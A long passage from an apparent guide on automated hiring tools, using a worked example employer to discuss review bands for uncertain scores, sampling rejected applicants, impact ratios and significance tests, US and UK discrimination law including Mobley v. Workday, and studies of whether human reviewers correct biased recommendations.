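Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how accuracy changes for different groups when a model skips cases where its confidence is low. They used five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, none about hiring. Average accuracy improved on all five, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained less than the others and sometimes lost accuracy. On a language task, dropping the less confident half of the answers raised the worst group's accuracy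 from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On photos of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model answered fewer cases.

This is because the worst-served groups had many confident mistakes, which no confidence threshold removes. Suppose Brackwater's tool judges 1,000 people with British qualifications and 1,000 with foreign ones.

| | British qualifications | Foreign qualifications |
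|---|---|---|
| Mistakes with no review band | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Applicants in the band | 200 | 150 |
| Mistakes that the band catches | 80 | 60 |
| Mistakes left among automatic decisions | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 140 of 850 (16.5%) |

Both groups are better off, even if the reviewers are perfect, but the gap between their error rates on automatic decisions has grown from 10 percentage points to 14. When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, letting the models decline to answer helped all of them, so the first remedy is to train the hiring tool the same way.

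Later work has mostly supported the warning. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) compared several methods and found that declining to predict reduced errors but didn't balance the predictions between groups. Methods that always predicted did best on five of six fairness measures. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which predicted pupils' answers to questions, a system that deferred on 20% of cases did so at similar rates for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender (19% to 22%), but its rate ranged from 15% to 29% across school years. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups get equal referral rates at every possible mark only if their scores are distributed identically. Referral rates will therefore almost certainly differ between groups, and an employer has to look at how the difference affects people.

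Being in the band can itself be a disadvantage. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, a study of lending and predictions of reoffending under UK law, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that a neutral uncertainty threshold can lead to unlawful discrimination if one group's cases more often go to slower and less consistent manual review. They prefer to show the decision-maker the prediction with a warning flag rather than hide it, though they say it is uncertain whether this improves decisions. The flag can also mislead. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a workshop with 30 recruiters, human resources staff and policymakers, where one participant pointed out that recruiters might take the tool's uncertainty as a weakness in the candidate. Brackwater can reduce the harm of delay by keeping interview places open until it has decided about everyone in the band.

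Another option is to give each group its own marks. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) shows how to do this so that groups get equal rates of referral and of positive decisions, assuming that whoever handles the referred cases is accurate and fair. The 1991 US ban on adjusting test scores also covers different cut-off scores by race, sex or national origin, so an American employer would be taking a serious risk. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) has an approach that is easier to defend, which is to also refer cases that match a known pattern of discrimination. If Brackwater knew that its tool undervalued foreign qualifications, it could have a person review every rejected applicant who has one, whatever their score.

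### Sampling the confident rejections

Brackwater's campaign has 5,000 applicants. The tool puts 900 in the band, and other triggers, such as a disputed fact or a failed upload, send 150 more to a person. It advances 1,000 automatically and rejects 2,950.

Reviewing the scores inside the band can't show how many of those 2,950 are able. Suppose a misread CV leaves Daniel with a score of 0.03. The wrong dates make his score both wrong and low enough to look certain, so it falls outside the band. Lowering the mark far enough to include him would add hundreds of other reviews, and the next misread CV might score 0.01. The trigger for unexplained years would send his application to a person, but it works only for a fault that Brackwater has already thought of.

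Brackwater checks a random sample of 150 of the 2,950 rejections to estimate how many contain mistakes it didn't anticipate, and holds all 2,950 until the check is finished. Every rejection must have the same chance of selection, because if recruiters chose the ones that looked doubtful, the check would miss mistakes in rejections they didn't doubt.

Brackwater gives all 150 applicants the same 20-minute interview it used in its calibration trial. A quick read of the applications would be too inaccurate, because reviewers who wrongly approve 20% of unsuitable people would approve about 29 unsuitable applicants even if almost none of the 150 were able. The interviews take 50 hours, and Brackwater finds six able people, or 4%, and puts them through to the next stage.

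If 4% of all 2,950 are able, the tool has rejected about 118 able people. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 55 to 250. Even if Brackwater had found no able people in the sample, it couldn't have ruled out that the tool had rejected about 59, since at a true rate of 2% a sample this size would include none about one time in 20.

Brackwater can use the result to check calibration again. If the rejected applicants' scores average 0.02, it should have found about three able people. Even if the scores were well calibrated, it would find six or more about 8% of the time, so finding that many would be a reason to take a larger sample but wouldn't prove that the calibration is off.

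Brackwater should also ask why the tool scored those six so low. If four of them had worked abroad, it can search the other 2,800 for people who have too, and may find far more than four. A shared cause is quite likely, because confident mistakes cluster in the groups that a tool serves worst.

The sample can also be used to check the lower mark. Reviewing the other 2,800 would cost £28,000. At the sample's rate of 4%, this would find 112 able people, worth £22,400 to Brackwater at £200 each, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. At the top of the interval, it would find about 240, worth around £47,000, which is well above the cost. The break-even rate is 5%, the same as the lower mark. This is well inside the interval, so the sample can't show whether the review would be worthwhile. Even a sample of 600 with the same 4% would leave a range of about 3% to 6%, which still includes the break-even rate.

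*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, recommends reporting the errors among automatic decisions alongside the share of cases the tool decides, and stating the review time separately. Brackwater's tool decides 79% of cases. If 100 of the 1,000 people it advanced were unsuitable, its mistakes cost 118 × £200 + 100 × £50 = £28,600, or about £7 per automatic decision. The 1,050 reviews take 350 hours. A supplier that quoted only the £7 could lower it by sending more people to Brackwater's recruiters.

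### Who sets the costs

The decision not to review the other 2,800 depends on the £200 figure. Reviewing them all would pay for itself at £250 or more with perfect reviewers, or above about £610 with reviewers who misjudge 20% of each kind.

The £200 also leaves out Ruth's chance of a job, which is around 6% with 60 vacancies and about 1,000 able applicants. If the job would be worth £5,000 more to her than what she finds instead, losing that chance costs her £300. Adding this raises *F* to £500 and, with perfect reviewers, moves the lower mark from 0.05 to 0.02.

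If Brackwater wrongly rejects Ruth, another able applicant probably gets the job, because the number of vacancies doesn't change. An economist might therefore object to counting Ruth's loss without the other applicant's gain. That objection is sound when mistakes fall at random, since able people as a group lose very little, but not when mistakes keep falling on the same people. If fifty employers use the same tool and it misreads two-column CVs, Ruth loses all fifty chances. She is also unlikely to accept being treated as interchangeable with whoever replaced her.

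Since the weight to give Ruth's loss is a value judgement, it matters who makes it. A hiring manager with posts to fill will care more about wasted interviews than about able people who never get one, and the supplier isn't affected by either. Like the power to stop the tool, the decision should go to someone who isn't responsible for filling the vacancies, and that person should first hear from recruiters, staff representatives and, if possible, recent applicants. They will find a ratio easier to discuss than a sum of money. Brackwater's £200 and £50 mean that it would interview up to four unsuitable people to avoid missing one able one, and anybody can say whether that seems right.

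They should also see how many people each choice affects. If a lower mark of 0.02 would put 700 more applications in the band, reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 233 hours, and they can decide whether the extra fairness is worth that time. Those who dislike weighing Ruth's chance against reviewers' time can instead set a limit, such as the 3% in the conformal example, and let it determine the hours needed. An employer that keeps a supplier's default band has also accepted some ratio or limit, and should ask the supplier what it is.

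## Gaps in selection rates between groups

Brackwater applies the same lower mark to everyone, but it may still reject a much larger share of one group than of another. This can't be seen in a single application, so someone has to compare each group's totals. Almost any two groups will differ a little, so the employer has to decide in advance how large a gap needs a person's attention.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

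The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 40% of men and 30% of women pass a stage, the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. According to National Law Review, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a procedure has an adverse impact. The agencies that wrote the rule meant it as a rough way to find the gaps most worth investigating. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

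A supplier that advertises a ratio of 0.81 has not shown that its tool is lawful, and an employer with a ratio of 0.75 may be able to show that its test is job-related. The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool identifies able candidates, because an employer that drew names from a hat would have a ratio close to 1. A tool with a ratio of exactly 1 can still be unfair. Suppose 40% of the women who apply and 20% of the men could do the job, and the tool passes 30% of each group. It has rejected at least a quarter of the able women, while every able man may have passed.

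### A low ratio that chance could explain

Suppose 400 men and 100 women apply to Brackwater as drivers, and 120 men (30%) and 22 women (22%) pass. The women's impact ratio is 0.73. If two more women had passed, it would have been 0.80.

Brackwater can use a significance test to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a gap if men and women were equally likely to pass:

1. It combines the groups. Of 500 applicants, 142 passed, or 28.4%.
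2. It calculates the standard error, the typical size of a gap that arises by chance: √(0.284 × 0.716 × (1/400 + 1/100)) = 0.050, or 5 percentage points.
3. It divides the actual gap by the standard error. The result, called *z*, is 0.08 ÷ 0.050 = 1.6.

Chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. This gap isn't significant, but that doesn't mean the tool treats women fairly. With so few women, the gap would have been significant only if 20 or fewer had passed, a ratio of 0.67 or less.

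The four-fifths rule is also unreliable with these numbers. If men and women both had a 30% chance of passing, one group's pass rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's in about one campaign in five.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose a supplier combines many customers' results, and 50% of 10,000 men and 47% of 10,000 women pass. The ratio is 0.94, above four-fifths. The standard error of the gap is 0.7 percentage points, so *z* is 4.2, and chance would produce a gap this large about once in 45,000 trials. The gap is small but almost certainly real, and 300 more women would have passed at the men's rate. An employer needs the ratio to judge how big a gap is and the significance test to judge whether it could be chance.

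### How the pass mark changes the ratio

Depending on its pass mark, the same tool can select the lower-scoring group at more or less than four-fifths of the higher-scoring group's rate. This can happen, for example, when both groups' scores form bell curves of the same width and one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations higher.

| Share of the higher group that passes | Share of the lower group that passes | Impact ratio | Share of each group rejected |
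|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70.6% | 0.88 | 20% and 29.4% |
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 50% and 61.8% |
| 20% | 12.7% | 0.63 | 80% and 87.3% |

A supplier that quotes a ratio of 0.88 between groups' selection rates should also state the pass mark, since a customer with few vacancies might set a higher one and get 0.63 from the same software. An employer can improve its ratio by lowering the pass mark, but the gap between the groups' scores stays the same.

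When nearly everyone passes, it is better to compare rejection rates. If a knock-out question passes 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but the question rejects people in the second group at four times the rate. Small gaps also build up over several stages. A group with a ratio of 0.88 at each of three stages has a ratio of 0.68 for the whole process, because the ratios multiply.

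Combining different jobs can hide a gap completely. Suppose a tool screens men and women for phone work and warehouse work:

| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio of the group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone work | 160 of 800 (20%) | 48 of 400 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Warehouse work | 120 of 200 (60%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 288 of 1,000 (28.8%) | 0.97 |

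Women are selected at much lower rates than men for both jobs, but the combined rates are almost equal because more women applied for the job that is easier to get. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions Stanford research that similarly found that a hiring tool can pass a bias audit on its overall figures while systematically screening out Black applicants.

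### A trigger for gaps between groups

Brackwater can use these calculations as an escalation trigger, but it has to know which group each applicant belongs to. It asks applicants in a voluntary monitoring form and keeps their answers away from the scoring software and the recruiters. It treats those who don't answer as a separate group, because they may differ from those who do.

It then makes six comparisons: one for sex, one for age (under 40 against 40 and over) and four between ethnic groups. It makes these separately for each job and approved version at each of four stages: the knock-out questions, the CV score, the automated test and the recruiters' own decisions. The recruiters' decisions are included because recruiters can cause gaps as easily as software can. For disability, it uses paired CVs instead.

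The *z* calculation is reliable only if each group has at least about five expected passes and five expected rejections. But a test on so few people would miss most real gaps, so Brackwater waits until each group has 100 applicants, combining campaigns for the same job and version if it has to.

Six comparisons at four stages make 24 tests. If no group were at a disadvantage, there would be about a 71% chance that at least one test gave a *z* beyond ±1.96, assuming the tests are independent. Repeating the tests weekly for six weeks would produce about seven false alarms on average. Recruiters who investigate one false alarm after another will stop taking alarms seriously.

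Brackwater could raise the limit for *z* to 3 and test only once in each campaign, after the closing date and before the rejections go out. This would cut the chance of any false alarm to about 6%, but the test would miss more real gaps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24%, Brackwater would need about 860 applicants in each group with the usual limit and 1,600 with the stricter one. Brackwater makes up for this by also acting on a low ratio, but with a response that takes less work.

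| Result, with at least 100 applicants in each group | What Brackwater does |
|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8, *z* below 3 | Recruiters review the rejected applicants closest to the pass mark, from both groups, and Brackwater adds the totals to those of the next campaign |
| Ratio of 0.8 or more, *z* of 3 or more | Somebody finds the criterion that causes the gap and checks whether it predicts performance in the job |
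| Ratio below 0.8, *z* of 3 or more | Brackwater holds all rejections at that stage, and stops that part of the tool unless it can show that the job requires the criterion |

The drivers' campaign has a ratio of 0.73 and a *z* of 1.6, so it needs the case review. Suppose 60 of the 358 rejected applicants scored between 50 and 59. Reviewing them takes 20 hours, and the recruiters notice that many lost points for a career break. Brackwater rescores all 500 applicants without that deduction. Now 122 men and 28 women pass, and the ratio is 0.92. The eight people who moved above the pass mark go to the next stage.

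The recruiters reviewed both groups, and Brackwater removed the deduction for everyone. This matters in the United States because of *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for the exam's effect. An American employer that changes results to improve its ratio risks the same finding. An employer is safer if it tests its criteria on old applications before a campaign opens, when there are no results to discard, and keeps evidence that any criterion it drops was a poor predictor.

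### What the UK regulator expects

In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO tells employers to adopt good practice in monitoring for fairness and bias, and to do more of it. The regulator has also committed to examining how major employers and recruitment platforms use automated decisions, looking for risks including discrimination, and to holding them to account if they fail to respect people's rights.

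The report's summary sets no minimum ratio, and British discrimination law has no four-fifths rule. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A British employer can use Brackwater's trigger, but it can't assume that a ratio of 0.85 is lawful.

In the ICO's research on public attitudes, people were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs but wary of online behavioural assessments. That wariness is a reason to publish results for the assessment stage separately, though it isn't evidence that the assessments have wider gaps between groups.

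### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

In American law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact when it excludes a larger share of one group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Title VII allows applicants to sue over this. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at ending the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That September, the EEOC told its staff in an internal memo to close all disparate-impact charges, according to press reports cited by National Law Review. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools with built-in biases.

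On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department went further, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office, which advises the government on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others. If employers can be liable for unequal results alone, they will protect themselves by choosing people according to race, as New Haven did when it discarded the exam. The Office would therefore allow claims only where the facts strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Under its reading:

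- an employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise;
- the applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap;
- the applicant must also identify an alternative that would work equally well and leave a smaller gap.

The Office also objected to the paperwork. The Guidelines list 34 essential items for documenting a study that compares test scores with job performance.

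*Ricci* shows that the worry about race-based decisions is justified, but the Office's reading of the statute is weak. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to require that a practice with a disparate impact be "consistent with business necessity", and the Office takes "necessity" to mean little more than "helpful". Under that reading, SEPTA could have defended its 12-minute run without the evidence that the Third Circuit demanded.

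The law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't bind the courts and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The Office accepted that statistics can be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. It set aside age discrimination claims and did not discuss the four-fifths rule.

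Federal agencies have since been withdrawing the Guidelines. According to National Law Review, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from the civil service rules, effective 31 July. The Labor Department's version, which covered federal contractors, ended on 26 October. The EEOC's version matters most for private employers. The agency planned to publish a rule withdrawing the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027, so employers should check whether it has. A separate proposal, at an earlier stage, would end the duty to keep the records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity.

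The EEOC also voted 2 to 1 on 28 October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records. National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* predicts that the agency will leave disparate-impact cases about such records to private lawsuits. An employer is therefore much less likely to face a federal investigation over a low ratio than it was in 2024, but rejected applicants can still sue. If the employer stopped calculating its ratios, the applicants' experts would calculate them instead.

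### States that keep the rule

Several states are moving the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable, according to National Law Review. New Jersey has adopted rules that codify this liability and cover automated hiring tools. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from 1 June 2027 its Human Rights Act will cover disparate impact in employment more broadly.

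In California, agencies investigating a complaint about an automated tool may consider whether the employer tested it for bias, according to National Law Review. They may count a lack of testing against the employer. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

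Colorado scaled back its rules this year, replacing a 2024 act that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems every year. In a December 2025 executive order, the president also claimed that federal policy overrides state AI rules, but the courts have not yet settled how far that claim reaches.

### New York City: publish the ratio, whatever it is

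Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that screens applicants with a covered tool must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios every year for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, and must post a summary online. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5. It doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

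The published ratio may also differ a lot from the ratio of the groups' pass rates at the employer. For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, not the share that reaches the employer's pass mark. Suppose again that two equally large groups have average scores 0.3 standard deviations apart. About 56% of the higher-scoring group and 44% of the lower-scoring one score above the median, so the auditor reports a ratio of 0.79. If the employer's pass mark admits only 20% of the higher-scoring group, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.63.

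Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool does so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing has no covered tool or is ignoring the law.

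The law gives employers little reason to publish when in doubt, because a low ratio on a website could help someone sue them. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but Mills reports that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found fault with the city's enforcement. The law is still of some use to employers choosing a tool, because they can ask a supplier for its New York audits and recalculate the ratios at their own pass mark.

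### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American case about such gaps concerns Workday, whose software employers use to manage recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023, according to PPC Land. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and was rejected for all of them. The EEOC supported him early in the case, relying on guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

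Workday argues that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday as a group. Workday had said it doesn't recommend anyone, but the judge pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as, for example, "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She thought one body of evidence could show whether the system disadvantages older people, even if employers relied on the recommendations to different degrees.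 The plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations at that stage, so the order was not a finding that the software discriminates.

Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of 6 March 2026 changed little. In June the judge let claims under California law go ahead, although the applicants and the jobs were outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the software from its California headquarters. Sellers reports that the judge also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment like Ruth's year out of work. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

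The plaintiffs then asked for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their main evidence is that the gap in rejections exceeded 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and 15 for women. These are *z* values, so they rule out chance if the calculations are right, but they don't show how large the gaps are. If half of the white applicants passed and each group had a million applicants, a *z* of 18 would mean that 48.7% of Black applicants passed, a ratio of 0.97. With 10,000 in each group, it would mean about 37%, a ratio of 0.75. The selection rates will matter more to the judge's view of the harm than the number of standard deviations.

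In its reply on 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the gaps and didn't analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages.

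Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing these two sets of employers is the right approach, but the shared outcomes are weak evidence because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. It would be better to compare the gap in selection rates between groups at the 112 employers with the gap at the others.

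Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. If she breaks up the age group, its members can still sue individually, but few are likely to pay for experts to analyse a tool's scores in a dispute over a single job.

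## Who reviews, what they may overturn and whether review works

Workday argues in its defence that employers make the decisions, not its software. Whether that is true of a particular employer depends on what its recruiters do once they open a file. Brackwater sends its recruiters about 1,200 cases per campaign, which wastes their time if they just approve the tool's output. Several teams have tested whether reviewers correct a tool's mistakes, and their results look contradictory at first.

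### Do reviewers correct a biased tool?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave online participants in the United States four minutes to read five CVs for a job and choose three people to interview. Four of the CVs were about equally good, and their names and club memberships suggested that two belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth belonged to someone plainly unqualified. In some rounds participants also saw recommendations, supposedly from AI, in which the researchers had set the degree of racial bias. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 rounds.

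Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they saw no recommendations or balanced ones. When the tool recommended only one group for a well-paid job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. When the bias was milder, at a level the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted a long way towards non-white candidates when the tool recommended only those candidates for well-paid jobs.

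The four good candidates were so similar that participants lost nothing in quality by following the tool. Few real reviewers compare four equal CVs, and most of the participants had little or no hiring experience, although experience made no detectable difference. Still, a review band produces close calls under time pressure, so the result is more relevant to Brackwater's 900 band cases than to an obvious error like Daniel's dates.

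The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited professionals instead. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany each make twelve choices between two applicants. The human resources staff chose whom to "hire" from people who had earlier done sums against the clock, and earned more if they picked the applicant who had got more sums right. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" tool that used both and favoured men and Germans.

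The participants did not follow either tool very closely, and they followed the fair one no more than the generic one. When the tool graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the grades. The tools still changed whom they favoured. Without AI they had favoured women, but they showed no such preference with the fair tool and favoured men with the generic one. This happened although the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic tool might lead them to discriminate. The fair tool did not reduce nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

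The difference in tasks probably explains the gap between 90% and 55%. Wilson's participants had a minute per CV and nothing to separate the candidates, whereas the European professionals could see each applicant's age, education, income and interview score, and had preferences about all of them. In both experiments, a biased tool moved people's choices in its own direction, so a reviewer can disagree with a tool nearly half the time and still pass on some of its bias.

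Field evidence from Denmark is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the software suggested 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look at the suggestions or skip them, then search the database and contact anyone they liked, but they couldn't see names, photos or gender. Kaya and Bogers calculated the impact ratio for women.

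| Who chose | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top suggestions) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the suggestions, then searched | 0.85 |
| – people they picked from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| – people they found in their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

The ratio also rose with the attention a candidate received. When recruiters skipped the suggestions, it was 0.69 for the people whose summaries they saw and 0.81 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers conclude that deliberation makes lists fairer.

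That may be right, but the recruiters themselves decided when to use the suggestions, often according to how hard a vacancy looked, so the vacancies in the second and third rows may differ in other ways. The ratio compares everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job, and Jobindex doesn't know who got a job. The study therefore supports the claim that recruiters who can't see gender and have time to search will reduce a tool's gender gap, but it doesn't show whether they chose better people.

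In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua also argues that a more accurate tool gives recruiters less reason to make an effort, which can make joint decisions worse. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs. According to Kaya and Bogers' summary, experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, and did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Brackwater should therefore retest its reviewers when it approves a more accurate version of its tool.

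### Do overrides pick better people?

An employer also wants to know whether the people it hires after a recruiter overturns a rejection can do the job. The best evidence predates language models. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could use or ignore the rating. Hoffman, Kahn and Li can't name the job but compare it to data entry or call-centre work, which is close to Brackwater's.

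People hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer. Hoffman and colleagues looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers and counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with stays 6% to 7% shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate. Green and yellow applicants whom managers first passed over and later hired stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Where the firms measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions led to faster work that made up for the shorter stays.

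Managers weren't randomly assigned to make exceptions. The data also don't record which applicants turned a job down, so some managers may have hired yellow applicants only because the green ones had refused. The result held when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. They also compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The finding is fairly solid for simple jobs, but the researchers caution that a manager's own knowledge may be worth more in complex ones. In Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman says that the pattern wasn't the same for every manager, and recommends that firms guide human judgement rather than remove it.

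The firms' managers did not have to explain their exceptions, so the result averages over good reasons and bad ones. An exception made by a manager who knew the test had misread someone's answers counts the same as one made by a manager who liked an applicant's handshake. None of these studies compares overrides that have a written reason with overrides on instinct. The more modest case for requiring reasons is that someone else can check them. Anybody can confirm Daniel's ten years on the helpline from his CV, but nobody can check "I had a good feeling about him". In interviews after the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals asked for better guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

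### A review from start to finish

Samira ran a café for six years and has never worked in a call centre. Brackwater's tool gives her a score of 0.34, which is inside the review band, so the tool makes no decision about her.

1. **Assignment.** Software gives her case to a trained reviewer at random. The reviewer must not have made an earlier decision about her, work for someone who did, or be responsible for filling the vacancy. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so a reviewer under pressure to fill posts by Friday is a poor choice.
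2. **Reading the application.** The reviewer reads what Samira sent. The screen hides her name, her score and the fields that the software extracted.
3. **Answering the questions.** For each job requirement the reviewer answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and copies the line of the application that supports the answer. She then notes any missing information that could change the result, and chooses to advance or reject. The form locks this first decision.
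4. **Comparing.** The screen now shows the extracted fields, the score and the tool's main reasons. The reviewer checks the fields against the original. If she changes her decision, she writes down what in the application changed her mind, whether she has moved towards the tool or away from it.
5. **Recording the reason.** She names the requirement and the evidence.
6. **Telling the applicant.** Samira hears the result and who made the decision.

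The requirement is experience of dealing with complaints. In her application, Samira mentions refunds, a dispute with a supplier and a customer who had an allergic reaction, so the reviewer answers "yes" and advances her. The tool's reason for the low score, "no customer service experience", doesn't change the reviewer's mind, because working in a café involves serving customers. A good reason for the override is "Handled complaints and refunds for six years; the job doesn't require a call centre". The form should reject a vague reason such as "Seems like a people person".

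The order matters because of what Wilson's participants did when they saw the recommendation along with the CVs. If the reviewer records a first decision before seeing the score, that decision can't be a copy of it. Brackwater could hide the score throughout and would lose little for cases in the band, since the tool is unsure about them. It shows the score at the end because the score can reflect something a tired reader missed, and because comparing it with the reviewer's decision reveals misread fields. If someone in Colorado asks for a review after a rejection, Brackwater skips step 4, since the state's adopted rules don't allow AI to assist.

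"Can't tell" should lead to a question to the applicant, as a missing certificate does.

A rejection message should be specific enough for the applicant to spot a mistake. It could read: "A recruiter read your application. The job needs experience of handling complaints, and we found no example of it. If we missed one, reply by 14 March." An employer should include the first sentence only if a recruiter did read the application. Colorado's August draft rules similarly required the notice to explain the roles of the software and any human reviewers and give the main reasons for the outcome, according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). A general reference to internal policy wasn't enough. Employers should check the adopted text for the final wording.

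### Who may overturn what

Brackwater will find out at the interview if a reviewer wrongly advances Samira, but it won't find out if a reviewer wrongly rejects her. It therefore lets any trained reviewer overturn a rejection alone, with a written reason, but asks for a second reviewer before anybody rejects an applicant who scored 0.60 or more, as it already does for suspected dishonesty. A hiring manager can't remove someone from the interview list without going through the same process.

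Some reviewers will want to reject a high scorer because something about the application bothers them. Metaview, which sells recruitment software, advises against rejecting on a hunch and suggests a screening call about the concern. That is sensible here too, because a call takes less time than a dispute between two reviewers.

The second reviewer reads the application without knowing what the first decided. If they disagree, the applicant gets an interview. When two equally accurate reviewers make their mistakes independently and reach opposite conclusions, their opinions cancel out and the best estimate is still the original score. A score of 0.60 is three times the 0.20 at which an interview becomes worthwhile. If the disagreement is about dishonesty, the applicant gets to discuss the evidence, and the suspicion is dropped unless that discussion supports it.

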